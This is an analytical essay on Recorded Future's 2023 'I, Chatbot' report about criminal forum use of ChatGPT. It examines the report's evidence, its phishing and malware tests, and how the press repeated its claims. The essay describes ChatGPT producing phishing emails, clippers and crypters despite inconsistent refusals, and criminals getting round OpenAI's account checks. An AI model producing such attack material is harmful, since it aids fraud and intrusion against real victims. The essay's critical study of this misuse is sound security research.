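# Recorded Future's "I, Chatbot" report on early criminal interest in ChatGPT, January 2023

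## What was known about criminals and ChatGPT before the report?

Recorded Future's *I, Chatbot* is a 23-page analysis of how members of criminal internet forums discussed and used ChatGPT in the eight weeks after OpenAI released it. Insikt Group, the security company's research division, published the report on 26 January 2023. Its main judgement is that ChatGPT lowers the barrier to entry for criminals with little programming skill. The barrier to entry is the skill, money or contacts a newcomer needs to commit a given kind of cybercrime.

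Researchers at Check Point, another security company, had already made the same point in mid-December 2022, and by early January Forbes was quoting an outside expert who said the same. Insikt Group also reproduced some of the forum threads that Check Point had described, so the earlier work is part of the report's evidence as well as its background.

### Recorded Future and Insikt Group

Threat intelligence is the collection and analysis of information about attackers, and companies often sell it as a service. Recorded Future, a Boston company founded in 2009, was a large seller of it. In January 2023 the company said it had more than 1,500 business and government clients in over 60 countries. Its main product is a searchable platform. Software continuously gathers material from the open web, technical sources and the dark web (sites reachable only with special software), and human analysts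 interpret it.

Recorded Future (2017) announced its research arm, Insikt Group, in May of that year, naming it after the Swedish word for "insight". The company says the group's staff have government, law enforcement, military and intelligence backgrounds. They write for paying customers and for the public. According to Recorded Future's *An Inside Look at How Insikt Group Produces Leading Threat Research*, they also look for new sources and help to improve the company's product. A free public report is research, but it also shows potential customers what a subscription might buy. The company therefore had little commercial reason to announce that ChatGPT made no difference to crime, though that doesn't make its findings wrong.

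Recorded Future has only partly disclosed how its analysts work on the forums. For *Thieves and Geeks* (2018), a study of Russian and Chinese hacking communities, they used the company's own product and talked to forum members through invented Russian and Chinese personas. *I, Chatbot* has no comparable note on method, so readers cannot tell whether the analysts only read the ChatGPT threads or also questioned the people who wrote them.

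### The forums

Insikt Group described its sources as "dark web and special-access" forums, though some were less secretive than that phrase suggests. A special-access forum requires registration, an invitation, payment or vetting, whether or not it is on the dark web.

"I, Chatbot" labels Cracked, an English-language forum, "low-tier", but the forum was large. The US Justice Department's *Cracked and Nulled Marketplaces Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* lists over four million users and more than 28 million posts advertising cybercrime tools and stolen information. Cracked operated from March 2018 until police seized it in January 2025.

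BreachForums was a "mid-tier" forum where members traded stolen databases. It ran on the ordinary web, and anyone could read much of it, according to CPS-VO, a research network's website. In March 2023, seven weeks after *I, Chatbot* came out, the Justice Department announced the arrest of the forum's founder. The forum claimed more than 340,000 members at the time.

The "top-tier" forums in the report are XSS and Exploit, both Russian-language. Comparitech, a consumer security site, lists both among the places where criminals sell access to hacked networks and recruit partners for ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment. After a suspected XSS administrator was arrested in 2025, The Record, a news outlet that Recorded Future owns, reported that Europol put the forum's registered users at more than 50,000. The report also draws on Zelenka, a Russian-language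 forum once known as LolzTeam, but doesn't assign it a tier.

Insikt Group never defined these tiers, but a description by Flashpoint, another threat-intelligence company, suggests what people in the trade tend to mean by them. In Flashpoint's account, the top forums attract people who sell network access, write malware or develop ways to exploit software flaws, and they protect large deals with arbitration, deposits from sellers and escrow. Low-barrier forums trade in mass-market goods such as cracked subscription accounts. If Insikt Group had something similar in mind, a ChatGPT thread on XSS deserves more attention than one on Cracked. But a tier describes a forum, not each of its members, and the 50,000 registered users presumably included plenty of beginners.

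### What a forum post can show

A forum post is good evidence that somebody wrote it on a certain date. If the post includes code, an analyst can read and run it to see what it does. But the analyst has to take the poster's word that ChatGPT wrote the code, and usually can't find out whether anybody used it against a victim.

The posters have reasons to mislead, such as building a reputation or selling something. Recorded Future found people who claimed to make more than $4,000 a day by passing off ChatGPT's work as their own, and judged the figure possible but probably exaggerated to attract attention. Forum members also scam each other, which the security company Sophos was describing in a series in December 2022, as ChatGPT was spreading.

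Public forum threads could also understate criminal use, because a skilled criminal who found a profitable use for ChatGPT had good reason to keep quiet about it. The threads therefore probably over-represent beginners, show-offs and vendors. They give a reasonable idea of what these people found interesting, but are poor evidence of how much crime ChatGPT caused. Even if no impressive malware appeared on the forums, someone could still have made some.

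### ChatGPT at its launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The model came from the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI (2022) explained in the launch post that it had trained the model further on conversations people wrote for that purpose and on people's rankings of its answers. A user typed a request in ordinary language and got back an essay, an email, a translation or working code. The user could then point out a mistake and ask for another version. OpenAI's first example was a programmer asking for help with faulty code.

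OpenAI also trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and used a separate filter to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content. Such measures are known as guardrails. OpenAI acknowledged that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", that the filter would miss some unsafe content, and that slightly rewording a prompt could change the answer. It also warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible-sounding answers that were wrong. This matters for unskilled criminals, because someone who cannot program may struggle to notice that a program is broken.

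Anyone with an OpenAI account could use the chatbot for free, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported. Getting an account was harder in Russia, where would-be users ran into checks on their IP address, payment card and phone number, according to Check Point's *Russian Hackers Attempt to Bypass OpenAI’s Restrictions for Malicious Use of ChatGPT* (13 January 2023). Check Point's researchers thought these checks were not very hard to get round and had seen Russian-speaking criminals discussing how to do it. Recorded Future also found a member of XSS asking for help because OpenAI's phone check would not accept a Russian number.

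OpenAI's rules shut out many likely members of XSS and Exploit, the two forums that Insikt Group ranked highest. This is some reason to expect little early evidence from those forums, regardless of their members' skill.

### Check Point's experiment and its three cases

Check Point, an Israeli company, published its first study, *OpwnAI* (Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen, 2022), on 19 December 2022, before it had any criminal cases to report. The researchers tried to build a complete attack without writing any of the code themselves. ChatGPT wrote a phishing email made to look as if it came from a hosting company, then the malicious code for an attached spreadsheet. The researchers used Codex, a separate OpenAI model specialised in code, to write the program that would give an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. Codex also produced some scanning tools and a check meant to hinder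 security analysts.

The experiment showed that the two models could produce all the parts of an attack, but not that a novice could have got them to do so. Ben-Moshe and colleagues are professional security researchers who knew which parts an attack needs, asked for each in turn, sent weak versions back for improvement and put the results together. They nevertheless concluded that the technology "lowers the required entrance bar" for low-skilled attackers, which was also the main judgement of Insikt Group's report more than five weeks later. They added that simple procedures could defend against the attack they had built.

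Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), published on 6 January, examined whether real criminals were using ChatGPT this way. It documented three cases. Check Point did not name the forum, but Recorded Future later showed the stealer and encryption threads, and apparently the marketplace thread, on BreachForums.

| Date of post | What the member shared | What Check Point found |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2022 | An encryption script by "USDoD" | A jumble of functions that would need repairs before it could serve as ransomware |
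| 29 December 2022 | An infostealer, malware that copies data from a victim's computer | It worked, in a basic way |
| 31 December 2022 | Code for a dark web marketplace | A component that looked up cryptocurrency prices |

The infostealer searched a computer for 12 common file types, copied the files it found, compressed the copies and sent them to the attacker unencrypted, so a third party might have intercepted them. Its author said he was using ChatGPT to recreate malware from published research. He had previously shared several attack scripts and pirated copies of a spying tool for Android phones. Check Point Research concluded that he was technically minded and was posting to show less capable members what they could do.

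USDoD fits the barrier-to-entry argument better. He said that the encryption script was the first he had written, and when another member remarked that it looked like OpenAI's work, he agreed that the chatbot had helped him finish it. Check Point's analysts judged his technical skills to be limited. Although ChatGPT may have helped him write code, he already had contacts and a criminal trade as an active, well-regarded forum member who sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies.

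None of the three is a clear example of ChatGPT turning an outsider into a cybercriminal. Check Point Research overstated its evidence when it wrote that some of the cases "clearly showed" that many criminals using OpenAI's tools had no development skills at all. Only USDoD's case comes close to showing this, and it concerns one man. Check Point was more careful elsewhere in the post, where it called the criminals' tools "pretty basic" and said it was too early to tell whether ChatGPT would become a favourite among criminals.

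Press coverage began the same day. In Forbes' *Armed With ChatGPT, Cybercriminals Build Malware And Plot Fake Girl Bots* (2023), Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout doubted that ChatGPT could yet write anything as complex as the major ransomware strains, but expected it to make it easier for novices to write something simpler. Alex Holden of Hold Security had seen dating scammers planning chatbots to keep their victims talking. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point thought the tool would help Russian hackers with poor English write convincing phishing emails. Phishing and chat seem more plausible early uses than malware, because a fraudster can judge a persuasive message more easily than code, which also has to run.

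In *ChatGPT-Written Malware*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2023) wrote that "we are seeing ChatGPT-written malware in the wild", though he did not know how much would come of it. "In the wild" usually means in use against real victims, but Check Point had documented forum posts. Stéphane Bortzmeyer commented under Schneier's post on 10 January that the Check Point report seemed far-fetched, and he suspected it was a bid for publicity. In his experience, ChatGPT helped with dull programming tasks but made big mistakes that only an expert would spot.

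### The influence-operations report

*I, Chatbot* warns about disinformation as well as malware and phishing. The background to that warning is *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI published on 11 January 2023. Two of the paper's six authors were policy researchers at OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses Propaganda and Hacking Risks, Researchers Say* (2023) pointed out, although one had since left.

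Goldstein and colleagues defined an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions of a target audience. They expected language models to change who runs such operations, how they are carried out and what they publish. Cheaper text would attract more propagandists and make campaigns easier to enlarge. Campaigns would also be harder to detect, since investigators often catch them by their copied and pasted messages. The researchers had high confidence that the models would be useful to propagandists, but they called their work "inherently speculative". Much of it grew out of a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. One of their open questions was when easy-to-use tools for generating text would reach the public, and ChatGPT had been online for six weeks by the time the paper appeared.

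Propagandists also need more than text. The paper lists four requirements: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience that believes it. ChatGPT made access much easier but did nothing obvious for distribution or belief. In CyberScoop's *Researchers*, a news story about the paper, Elias Groll noted that there was no evidence so far of language models being used in influence operations, and Goldstein warned against "threat inflation", saying that a useful tool would not give every campaign a large effect. Groll also cited a *Nature Communications* study from the same week that found no meaningful relationship between exposure to a Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 and changes in people's attitudes or votes.

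Goldstein and colleagues wrote mainly about governments, political actors and the firms that work for them. Insikt Group raised a similar concern about members of criminal forums, whose motives are more often financial than political.

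## What did the report find, and how did it test its claims?

Recorded Future listed four key findings on the first page of *I, Chatbot*:

1. ChatGPT lowers the barrier to entry for people with little technical skill, who need only an elementary understanding of security and computer science to get effective results.
2. Forum members were sharing ChatGPT conversations as proofs of concept for malware, phishing and other social engineering, disinformation, malvertising and money-making schemes.
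3. Criminals and other non-state actors pose the most immediate threat.
4. The analysts could replicate malicious code from the forums, despite having little time or experience with ChatGPT.

A proof of concept shows that something is possible, but it might not work in a real attack. Social engineering means tricking people into giving away information or access. Malvertising spreads malware through online adverts.

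The analysts were most worried about unskilled attackers: script kiddies (who rely on tools and code written by others), hacktivists, scammers, spammers and payment card fraudsters. They thought governments could also use ChatGPT for espionage, propaganda or disruptive attacks, but considered this less pressing. They had seen nothing as serious as ransomware or data extortion, though they didn't rule these out.

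Recorded Future did not explain how it compared these threats. Its evidence came from criminal forums, where government hackers have little reason to discuss their work, so its analysts were likely to see more unskilled criminals. The ranking is plausible, but the forums are poor evidence about the lower-ranked threats.

The report's timeline is also a little doubtful. The executive summary describes forum members sharing "buggy but functional malware" and other material within days of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November. But the earliest dated posts in the report's text and captions are a batch of adverts for money-making schemes from 16 December.

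### Reading posts and running tests

The analysts read forum posts and asked ChatGPT to produce the kinds of things the posts described. Of the report's 29 figures, 17 show forum posts, 11 show ChatGPT's output and one charts mentions of ChatGPT on the forums. Seven of the forum figures come from BreachForums and five from XSS.

If a forum member claims that ChatGPT wrote some malware, and ChatGPT then writes something similar for an analyst, the claim is more plausible. The test can't show that ChatGPT wrote the original, that the code worked against a victim or that anyone made money from it. ChatGPT also refused requests inconsistently, as OpenAI had warned it would.

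The tests are weaker still as evidence about the barrier to entry. Like Check Point's researchers, the analysts were professionals who knew what to ask for. To find out whether ChatGPT helps novices, researchers would need to compare novices who have it with novices who have only search engines and forum tutorials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used this design in another field, comparing novices using language models with novices working without AI and with human experts. A company writing within eight weeks of ChatGPT's launch could hardly have run such a trial. But Recorded Future stated its finding about the barrier to entry as fact, while it introduced its finding about non-state actors with "we believe".

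In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) question both kinds of evidence. They argue that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. They also think that lab tests by experienced researchers are a poor guide to what criminals do, partly because a criminal may be better off using a ready-made script. Their criticism of lab work applies less to Recorded Future than to more elaborate studies, since its analysts mostly made short, simple requests. Their point about ready-made scripts applies fully, because Recorded Future found that much of the code already had public equivalents.

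### Money-making schemes

Many of the early schemes involved no hacking. Forum members described taking jobs on freelancing sites and having ChatGPT do them in bulk. Others said they had used it to write e-books, which they sold under pen names. Other schemes used scripts to automate bets at online casinos, cheat in video games and steer people through affiliate links, which earn a commission on referred customers. The examples in the report are adverts and tutorials posted on the forum Cracked between 16 December and 2 January. Anyone could read many of the tutorials without registering.

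Recorded Future tested whether the freelance scheme was feasible by giving ChatGPT tasks from top-rated listings on Fiverr, a freelancing site. ChatGPT wrote essays on the causes of the American Revolution and on how many repetitions build muscle, and code for a web banner and a newsletter template. The longer pieces, of 500 to 1,000 words, took seconds. The analysts did not report grading the work or offering it to a client. The test therefore showed that a freelancer could produce such work very quickly. It did not establish that customers would keep paying for it, or that anyone was earning the $4,000 a day that some posters claimed.

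I would expect schemes like these to spread quickly, because they require almost no skill beyond writing a request.

Examples such as selling a ChatGPT-written e-book under a pen name are weaker evidence about cybercrime, though, because they may be dishonest but don't involve attacking anyone's computer.

On the Russian-language forum Zelenka, a member called Labellss advertised "ChatGPT-as-a-service", in which customers described the code they wanted and Labellss got it from the chatbot. Such a service would suit customers in Russia, where OpenAI's phone check made it hard to open an account, but "I, Chatbot" does not say whether Labellss offered it for that reason.

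### Phishing

The forum evidence on phishing was mostly discussion. On BreachForums, a member called Suzmoon started a thread about whether ChatGPT could be used for phishing. Another, ToyotaCorolla, discussed using emails written by ChatGPT to deliver infostealers or loaders, which are programs that install other malware. "I, Chatbot" does not report that either member had sent such an email to a victim.

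Recorded Future then asked ChatGPT to write two common kinds of phishing email. One used urgency and emotion to get the reader to download an attachment, and the other posed as an instruction from the reader's chief executive to click a link. Neither had the spelling mistakes, misused words or vague phrasing that often reveal phishing. The analysts presented the emails as examples of spearphishing, deceptive messages written for a particular person or organisation, but did not describe a particular target.

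The phishing test is the report's most convincing, because anyone can read the emails and judge whether they are fluent. The analysts expected criminals with poor English to benefit, including ransomware affiliates, who carry out attacks using a ransomware group's software, and initial access brokers, who break into networks and sell the access. That seems reasonable, since many such attackers had relied on machine translation. But the analysts didn't measure how many readers the emails would fool, or compare them with phishing emails written by people. They also cautioned that spearphishing alone isn't a sign of a coming ransomware attack, because many kinds of attacker use it.

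ChatGPT also wrote code for copying websites, including those of banks and card companies. A fraudster could use a copy to collect passwords. However, website-copying programs were common long before ChatGPT and have honest uses, so this is weak evidence that ChatGPT gave criminals a new ability.

The analysts listed several further scams that they believed ChatGPT could assist:

- business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment
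- romance scams and sexual blackmail
- impersonating a company's customer service staff
- pretexting, or inventing a story to obtain information
- diversion theft, or tricking someone into sending goods or information to the wrong place

"I, Chatbot" reported no concrete forum examples of any of these. Three weeks earlier, Alex Holden had told Forbes that dating scammers were planning chatbots, so the lack of examples doesn't mean nobody was interested.

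### Malware

The malware section has the most forum evidence, including the infostealer, encryption script and marketplace code that Check Point had already described. Recorded Future added five main cases, three of which involved clippers, crypters or drainers. When a victim copies a cryptocurrency address, a clipper replaces it with the attacker's, so the payment goes to the attacker. A crypter disguises malware from antivirus software, and a drainer empties a victim's cryptocurrency wallet.

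| Member and forum | What the member posted | What the analysts found or did |
|---|---|---|
| ch38urek, XSS | A Russian-language tutorial and an infostealer | The supposed Python code appeared to be PowerShell, a Windows scripting language; they reported no matching test |
| TrafficShop, XSS | A clipper | The code appeared to do what a clipper should; ChatGPT wrote similar programs for them |
| deadadam, Exploit | A thread about using ChatGPT to disguise code | ChatGPT wrote crypters for them |
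| Shrecklefish, Exploit | A claim to have made money "for weeks" from drainers and fraudulent crypto tokens | They reported no analysis of the code and no matching test |
| Legion_, Cracked | A bot to inflate play counts on SoundCloud, a music-streaming site | The "bot" was a basic request to the site's programming interface; ChatGPT wrote similar scripts for them |

The clipper test best supports the claim that the analysts could replicate malicious code from the forums. They did a preliminary analysis of a sample from XSS and got ChatGPT to write similar programs in three programming languages. The crypter test is less direct, because Recorded Future described deadadam as seeking a crypter, not sharing a finished one. A crypter is also useful only if it hides malware from antivirus software, and the analysts did not report testing theirs against any. The analysts considered the music bot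 they reproduced to be rudimentary.

In the infostealer tutorial, ch38urek mistook PowerShell for Python, an odd error for a competent programmer. High-profile members of XSS still praised the tutorial, and several people said they had used the code in developing their own malware. These accounts are the closest the report comes to showing that ChatGPT's output was useful to other criminals. But the evidence depends on the users' word, and they were reusing a script from a forum, which criminals could do before ChatGPT existed.

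Deadadam had previously dealt with initial access brokers linked to ransomware groups, so not everyone interested in ChatGPT was an isolated beginner. But Deadadam asking about ChatGPT does not show that a ransomware group used it.

Recorded Future also listed remote access trojans, which give an attacker control of a victim's computer, among the malware that ChatGPT could write effectively. The report includes no example of one from the forums or the analysts' tests.

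Recorded Future heavily qualified its malware claims. Most threads on the subject were speculation with no proof of concept, and the analysts thought most of their writers were non-technical and hoped to learn from experienced criminals. Much of the code that members shared resembled publicly available code. Some sellers offered simple scripts as ChatGPT malware, apparently to cheat novices who couldn't tell whether the code was useful.

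The analysts also believed most antivirus products would probably catch the malware, but they reported no scans. Botacin later found in *GPThreats-3* that GPT-3 could not write malware from a generic request, and that antivirus detection varied widely among the programs it did help produce.

With these qualifications, "I, Chatbot" makes the narrower argument that ChatGPT still lowered the barrier to entry for people who did not know where to start, by giving them examples and explanations on request. I think that is plausible.

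Unlike a script in a public repository, ChatGPT could answer a beginner's follow-up questions. That might help beginners learn, but the analysts did not observe anyone learning. Recorded Future's web version of the report leaves out all of these qualifications because it is an excerpt that stops before the threat analysis.

According to the full report, the forum members USDoD and 0x27, who had posted the infostealer that Check Point described, were using press articles about malicious uses of ChatGPT to raise their standing on BreachForums. The analysts worried that such coverage might be legitimising the two members, but still printed their usernames and screenshots of their posts.

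### Disinformation

The key findings mention forum members sharing ChatGPT conversations that enable disinformation, but the report shows no such conversation. All four figures in the disinformation section are ChatGPT's answers to the analysts: invented breaking-news posts, a template for a news agency's alert about a celebrity's death, reviews of a fictitious travel agency, and a list of ways criminals could use ChatGPT to spread disinformation. Malvertising has even less support because the report mentions it only in the key findings.

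The tests show that ChatGPT could write short, plausible falsehoods. Recorded Future expected criminals who sell disinformation services to use it against their customers' targets, and thought public relations firms might use it for fake testimonials. Fake reviews seem a more practical worry than fake news alerts, since a review site already has readers. A fake alert needs an account or website that people trust, and the analysts did not test whether anyone would believe or share one.

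### The passages ChatGPT wrote

Recorded Future had ChatGPT write all of the report's advice on mitigation, as well as the description of ChatGPT that opens the background section, and printed the answers verbatim. It clearly labelled both passages and said it wanted to show what the chatbot could do. The demonstration works quite well, including in a way the analysts may not have intended.

The background passage gives ChatGPT's release date as 2019, although the analysts give the correct date, 30 November 2022, both before and after the passage. ChatGPT seems to have confused itself with the older GPT models. The passage also describes it as unable to answer questions that depend on the context of a conversation, whereas OpenAI had introduced it as a chatbot that could answer follow-up questions. The analysts corrected neither error, and a reader new to the subject could easily have believed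 both.

The mitigation section matters more, because readers might act on it. ChatGPT generated the recommendations, which were better detection, monitoring for misuse, education, regulation and a community of responsible users. The analysts added none of their own. Most of the recommendations are for AI developers and governments, and offer little to a company trying to protect its own network. Several concern how to tell whether a GPT model wrote a piece of malware, but a defender mainly needs to stop the malware. The section contains nothing specific about phishing, the subject of the analysts' most convincing test.

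### Could criminals "train" ChatGPT?

Recorded Future's list of malware uses begins with the claim that criminals can train ChatGPT on existing malware code to develop variations that evade antivirus software. Taken literally, this claim was wrong in January 2023, but the trade publication CRN repeated it as one of the more advanced uses in *ChatGPT Is A ‘Powerful’ Tool For Cybercrime*.

Training changes the numbers inside a model that determine its answers. Pasting code into a conversation doesn't change those numbers, and only gives the model something to work from during that conversation. Developers had been able to fine-tune GPT-3, or train it further on their own examples, since December 2021, according to OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021). But they could not fine-tune ChatGPT. *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning now available (and new GPT3 models)*, a thread on OpenAI's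 developer forum, quotes the company's earlier documentation, which limited fine-tuning to four original models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

When the report came out, outsiders could not connect their own software to ChatGPT's model. It was available only through OpenAI's web interface until 1 March 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023). OpenAI then opened the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to developers, in an announcement now titled *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. It did not offer fine-tuning for the model until August.

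The analysts may have meant only that a user could paste in some code and ask for a different version. That was possible, at least for short programs, but they showed no forum example or test of it. They also suggested that the results would evade antivirus software, but two pages later they judged that most antivirus products would probably catch the code on the forums.

### The outlook

In the report's closing section, Recorded Future accepted that its code samples had equivalents in public sources. It argued that ChatGPT's ability to produce them quickly, to a user's specification, still suggested that people could develop advanced malicious code with GPT models. This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because advanced malware has to work as a whole and avoid detection on a real network, and the analysts had tested only small, separate programs.

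"I, Chatbot" had better grounds for predicting that the models would become faster, more accurate and better at complex tasks. It also predicted that future models would accept many kinds of data besides text, which might give attackers more ways to assemble code and other malicious infrastructure. It gave no dates or probabilities for any of these forecasts.

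## How strong was the forum evidence, and how was it repeated?

Recorded Future said its platform had found "approximately 1,582 references" to criminals discussing and sharing proof-of-concept malware code from ChatGPT. The count is the report's main evidence of how widespread this activity was, but it is hard to interpret because the analysts left out most of the details a reader would need.

### The count of 1,582

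"I, Chatbot" does not define "reference." Recorded Future's Korean edition translates the word in a chart caption as "number of mentions," which suggests that a reference is not a whole thread or a separate program. If so, ten people replying about one script in a single thread might have added ten to the total.

"I, Chatbot" also gives no dates for the search, although it can't have covered more than the first eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Nor does it mention removing duplicates, which could matter a lot because forum sellers often post the same advert in several places.

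The count also lacks a baseline. Posts about ChatGPT necessarily started from zero, so any interest would look like growth. It would be more useful to know how much malware code forum members were sharing anyway, and whether ChatGPT's code added to it or replaced some of it. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark web forum Dread, takes a longer view, covering the 58 months before ChatGPT's launch as well as the period after it. Members discussing fraud tools and techniques were already using some AI-related vocabulary before the launch.

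Recorded Future did not say how many posts it had searched. As a rough comparison, Cybersixgill, the rival company that published *State of the Cybercrime Underground 2023* (2023), collected about 10 million items a day from the open, deep and dark web. At that rate, 1,582 references in eight weeks would be about one item in 350,000. Recorded Future's collection may have been much larger or smaller, but 1,582 is not obviously a big number.

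The count is even less impressive because the 1,582 references probably include many from people discussing code they did not have. "I, Chatbot" acknowledges, in the paragraph after the count, that most posts about ChatGPT-written malware came without a proof of concept. If all 1,582 references were posts containing code, there would therefore have to be more than 3,164 posts about ChatGPT malware in total. That is possible, but the report names only six forum members who posted code.

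Hughes and colleagues documented their count much better in their 2026 study of cybercrime forums than Recorded Future did. They counted threads, listed their 13 search terms and gave exact dates. The search found 97,895 threads between November 2022 and December 2025. They then used a language model to pick out the threads about using AI to write code or hack, and it put 97.3% of the threads in a category for everything else. When the researchers read the threads it had picked out, about a fifth were completely unrelated. Some of the search terms, such as "model" and "prompt", have many other uses, so a keyword count can be far larger than the number of relevant discussions. Recorded Future may have filtered its results more strictly, but readers cannot check this.

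### Other companies' counts

Several other companies have published figures that look comparable. *Is ChatGPT Abused on the Dark Web?*, an early 2023 article by the web data company Webz.io, charted mentions of ChatGPT. The security company Kaspersky (2024) counted posts about illegal uses of ChatGPT and similar models. Flashpoint's *Navigating AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) gives by far the largest figure.

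| Company | Period | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | At most eight weeks to 26 January 2023 | References to criminals discussing and sharing ChatGPT's malware code | About 1,582 |
| Webz.io | December 2022 into January 2023 | All mentions of ChatGPT on the deep and dark web | A chart, with no total in the text |
| Kaspersky | 2023 | Dark web posts about illegal uses of ChatGPT and other language models | Nearly 3,000 |
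| Flashpoint | January to June 2026 | Posts about AI for criminal purposes | More than 22 million |

These figures do not form a coherent trend. Recorded Future's count works out at about 200 references a week and Kaspersky's at fewer than 60 posts a week, so criminal interest would have fallen by about 70% during 2023. Flashpoint's figure is about 850,000 posts a week, nearly 15,000 times Kaspersky's.

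The companies counted different things in different places. Webz.io included harmless mentions of ChatGPT, whereas Recorded Future looked for malware code. Kaspersky covered every illegal use but left out another 3,000 posts advertising ChatGPT accounts, some of which appeared in several channels. Flashpoint's page describes its 22 million posts once as covering only AI "toolkits for criminal deployment" and once as covering AI for crime in general, and it does not explain how Flashpoint counted them.

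The Cambridge archive that Hughes and colleagues used holds a little over 100 million posts and chat discussions, collected over more than 15 years. Flashpoint's six-month figure for AI alone is more than a fifth of that. Flashpoint may collect far more material, including many reposts, but its figure is weak evidence of how many criminals use AI.

Changes within one company's series are more informative, if its method stayed the same. Kaspersky's monthly count peaked in March 2023, and the discussions continued for the rest of the year. The decline after March could mean that the early excitement wore off, or that people moved their conversations somewhere more private. Some coverage gave the impression of steady growth, which the counts don't support. Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Cybercrime Discussions Spike to Nearly 3K Posts on Dark Web* (2024) described a year's total as a spike in its headline.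 TechRadar's *ChatGPT malware use is growing at an alarming rate* went further by treating posts about illegal uses as use of malware. Both articles mentioned the March peak, which came ten months before they were published.

### The publicity loop

Recorded Future noticed that reporting about the forums was affecting what people did there. Check Point Research's post of 6 January drew attention to 0x27's infostealer thread of 29 December and USDoD's encryption script. Forbes, Ars Technica and Axios (*Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware*, 2023) also published articles. The two members used the coverage to promote themselves on BreachForums, and Recorded Future gave them more publicity by reproducing one of 0x27's posts about it.

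The prospect of press attention gives forum members a reason to post ChatGPT malware whether or not it is any good. Press coverage also complicates the counts, because a post about a news article on ChatGPT malware could plausibly fit Recorded Future's description of a reference even if the poster had never used the chatbot. Webz.io's chart rises sharply from early January, about when Check Point's findings came out. Webz.io took the rise as a sign of growing interest among cybercriminals, but it also remarked that dark web users tend to keep up with the news, and some of the rise may have been people discussing it.

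Researchers can avoid feeding this loop. To protect the people they quoted, Hughes and colleagues did not name the forums they studied and altered every quotation. This also leaves forum members with nothing to boast about, but it prevents other researchers from looking up the original posts.

The same few cases also appeared in several reports. Of the six forum members whom *I, Chatbot* names as having posted code, three had apparently supplied Check Point's three cases. The two companies analysed the material separately, so Recorded Future's report is some check on Check Point's, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two unrelated sets of cases would have been. Webz.io also used the 29 December thread as an example, so someone who read all three accounts might easily have thought they described three different criminals.

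### What CRN kept and left out

CRN covered *I, Chatbot* on the day it came out. Most of the article accurately quotes or paraphrases the report, but it covers the claims more fully than the qualifications.

| Point in Recorded Future's report | Did CRN include it? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT lowers the barrier to entry | Yes, near the top |
| The platform found approximately 1,582 references | Yes, but without "approximately" |
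| Most malware threads appeared to be speculation | No |
| Most people discussing malware publicly were probably non-technical | No |
| Most antivirus products would probably catch the malware | Yes, near the end |
| Some sellers were cheating novices with simple scripts | No |
| None of the activity was as serious as ransomware or data extortion | No |
| Forum members were using press coverage to gain status | No |

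The most misleading omission is the point about speculation. In the report, it comes in the paragraph between the count and the antivirus caveat. CRN used the paragraphs on either side but skipped that one, so its readers got the number 1,582 without learning that most of the malware discussion involved no shared code.

CRN also changed the antivirus point slightly. Recorded Future had written that much of the code on the forums resembled public code, but CRN applied this to ChatGPT's code in general. The article's outside commentator, Russell Reeder, chief executive of the technology company Netrix Global, didn't think a layman could simply ask ChatGPT for malware.

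Shorter versions of the report, such as Recorded Future's web excerpt, omitted both the count and the caveat about speculation. Red Sky Alliance, another threat-intelligence organisation, reprinted the executive summary in its post *ChatGPT Review* and thanked Recorded Future for a "great" review, but it also attached the full report.

### Official and academic uptake

About two weeks after *I, Chatbot* was published, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency credited Check Point and Recorded Future in its monthly bulletin with finding programs written by ChatGPT on the dark web (CSA, 2023). Its two examples were a program that finds and steals common file types and a script that generates cryptographic keys. These details match Check Point's account of the threads by 0x27 and USDoD. Recorded Future had covered both threads but did not mention the file types or the keys. CSA knew of *I, Chatbot*,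 but could have written the passage from Check Point's post alone.

CSA agreed that ChatGPT would help novices most, by helping them learn faster. It was much less worried about malware, and called ChatGPT's coding ability "mostly an extended proof-of-concept" for the time being. It thought that using the chatbot's programs in an actual attack would take more expertise than most novice hackers had. That is a better reading of the evidence than Recorded Future's first key finding, which did not distinguish learning about attacks from carrying them out.

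Officials were already concerned before *I, Chatbot*. On 17 January, the US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3, published *Artificial Intelligence and Its Current Potential to Aid in Malware Development* (2023). HC3 judged that criminals could already use AI to develop malware and phishing messages, but that such use was very limited and required a sophisticated user. This is almost the opposite of the claim that AI had lowered the barrier for beginners, although HC3 expected a major change once the technology became easier to use.

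Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023), published in March by the European Union's police agency, was based on workshops with the agency's own experts. Like Recorded Future, Europol expected the chatbot to help people with little knowledge of coding. Its section on cybercrime cites Check Point, not Recorded Future. Europol wrote that malicious actors had quickly exploited ChatGPT to create malware, but the Check Point post it cited, from December 2022, described only the company's own experiment, not malware made by criminals.

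Hughes and colleagues' academic paper on the same subject has 95 references, but *I, Chatbot* is not among them. The researchers were wary of security companies' reports in general, so the omission may reflect that wariness more than their view of this report.

### What Recorded Future added

The claim about the barrier to entry became common, but its spread isn't evidence of Recorded Future's influence. Check Point Research had made the same claim in December, and Schneier wrote on 10 January that ChatGPT gave "script kiddies" new capabilities, though he didn't think its code was very good. Recorded Future linked to the articles in Forbes, Ars Technica and Axios, so its analysts knew the argument was already circulating.

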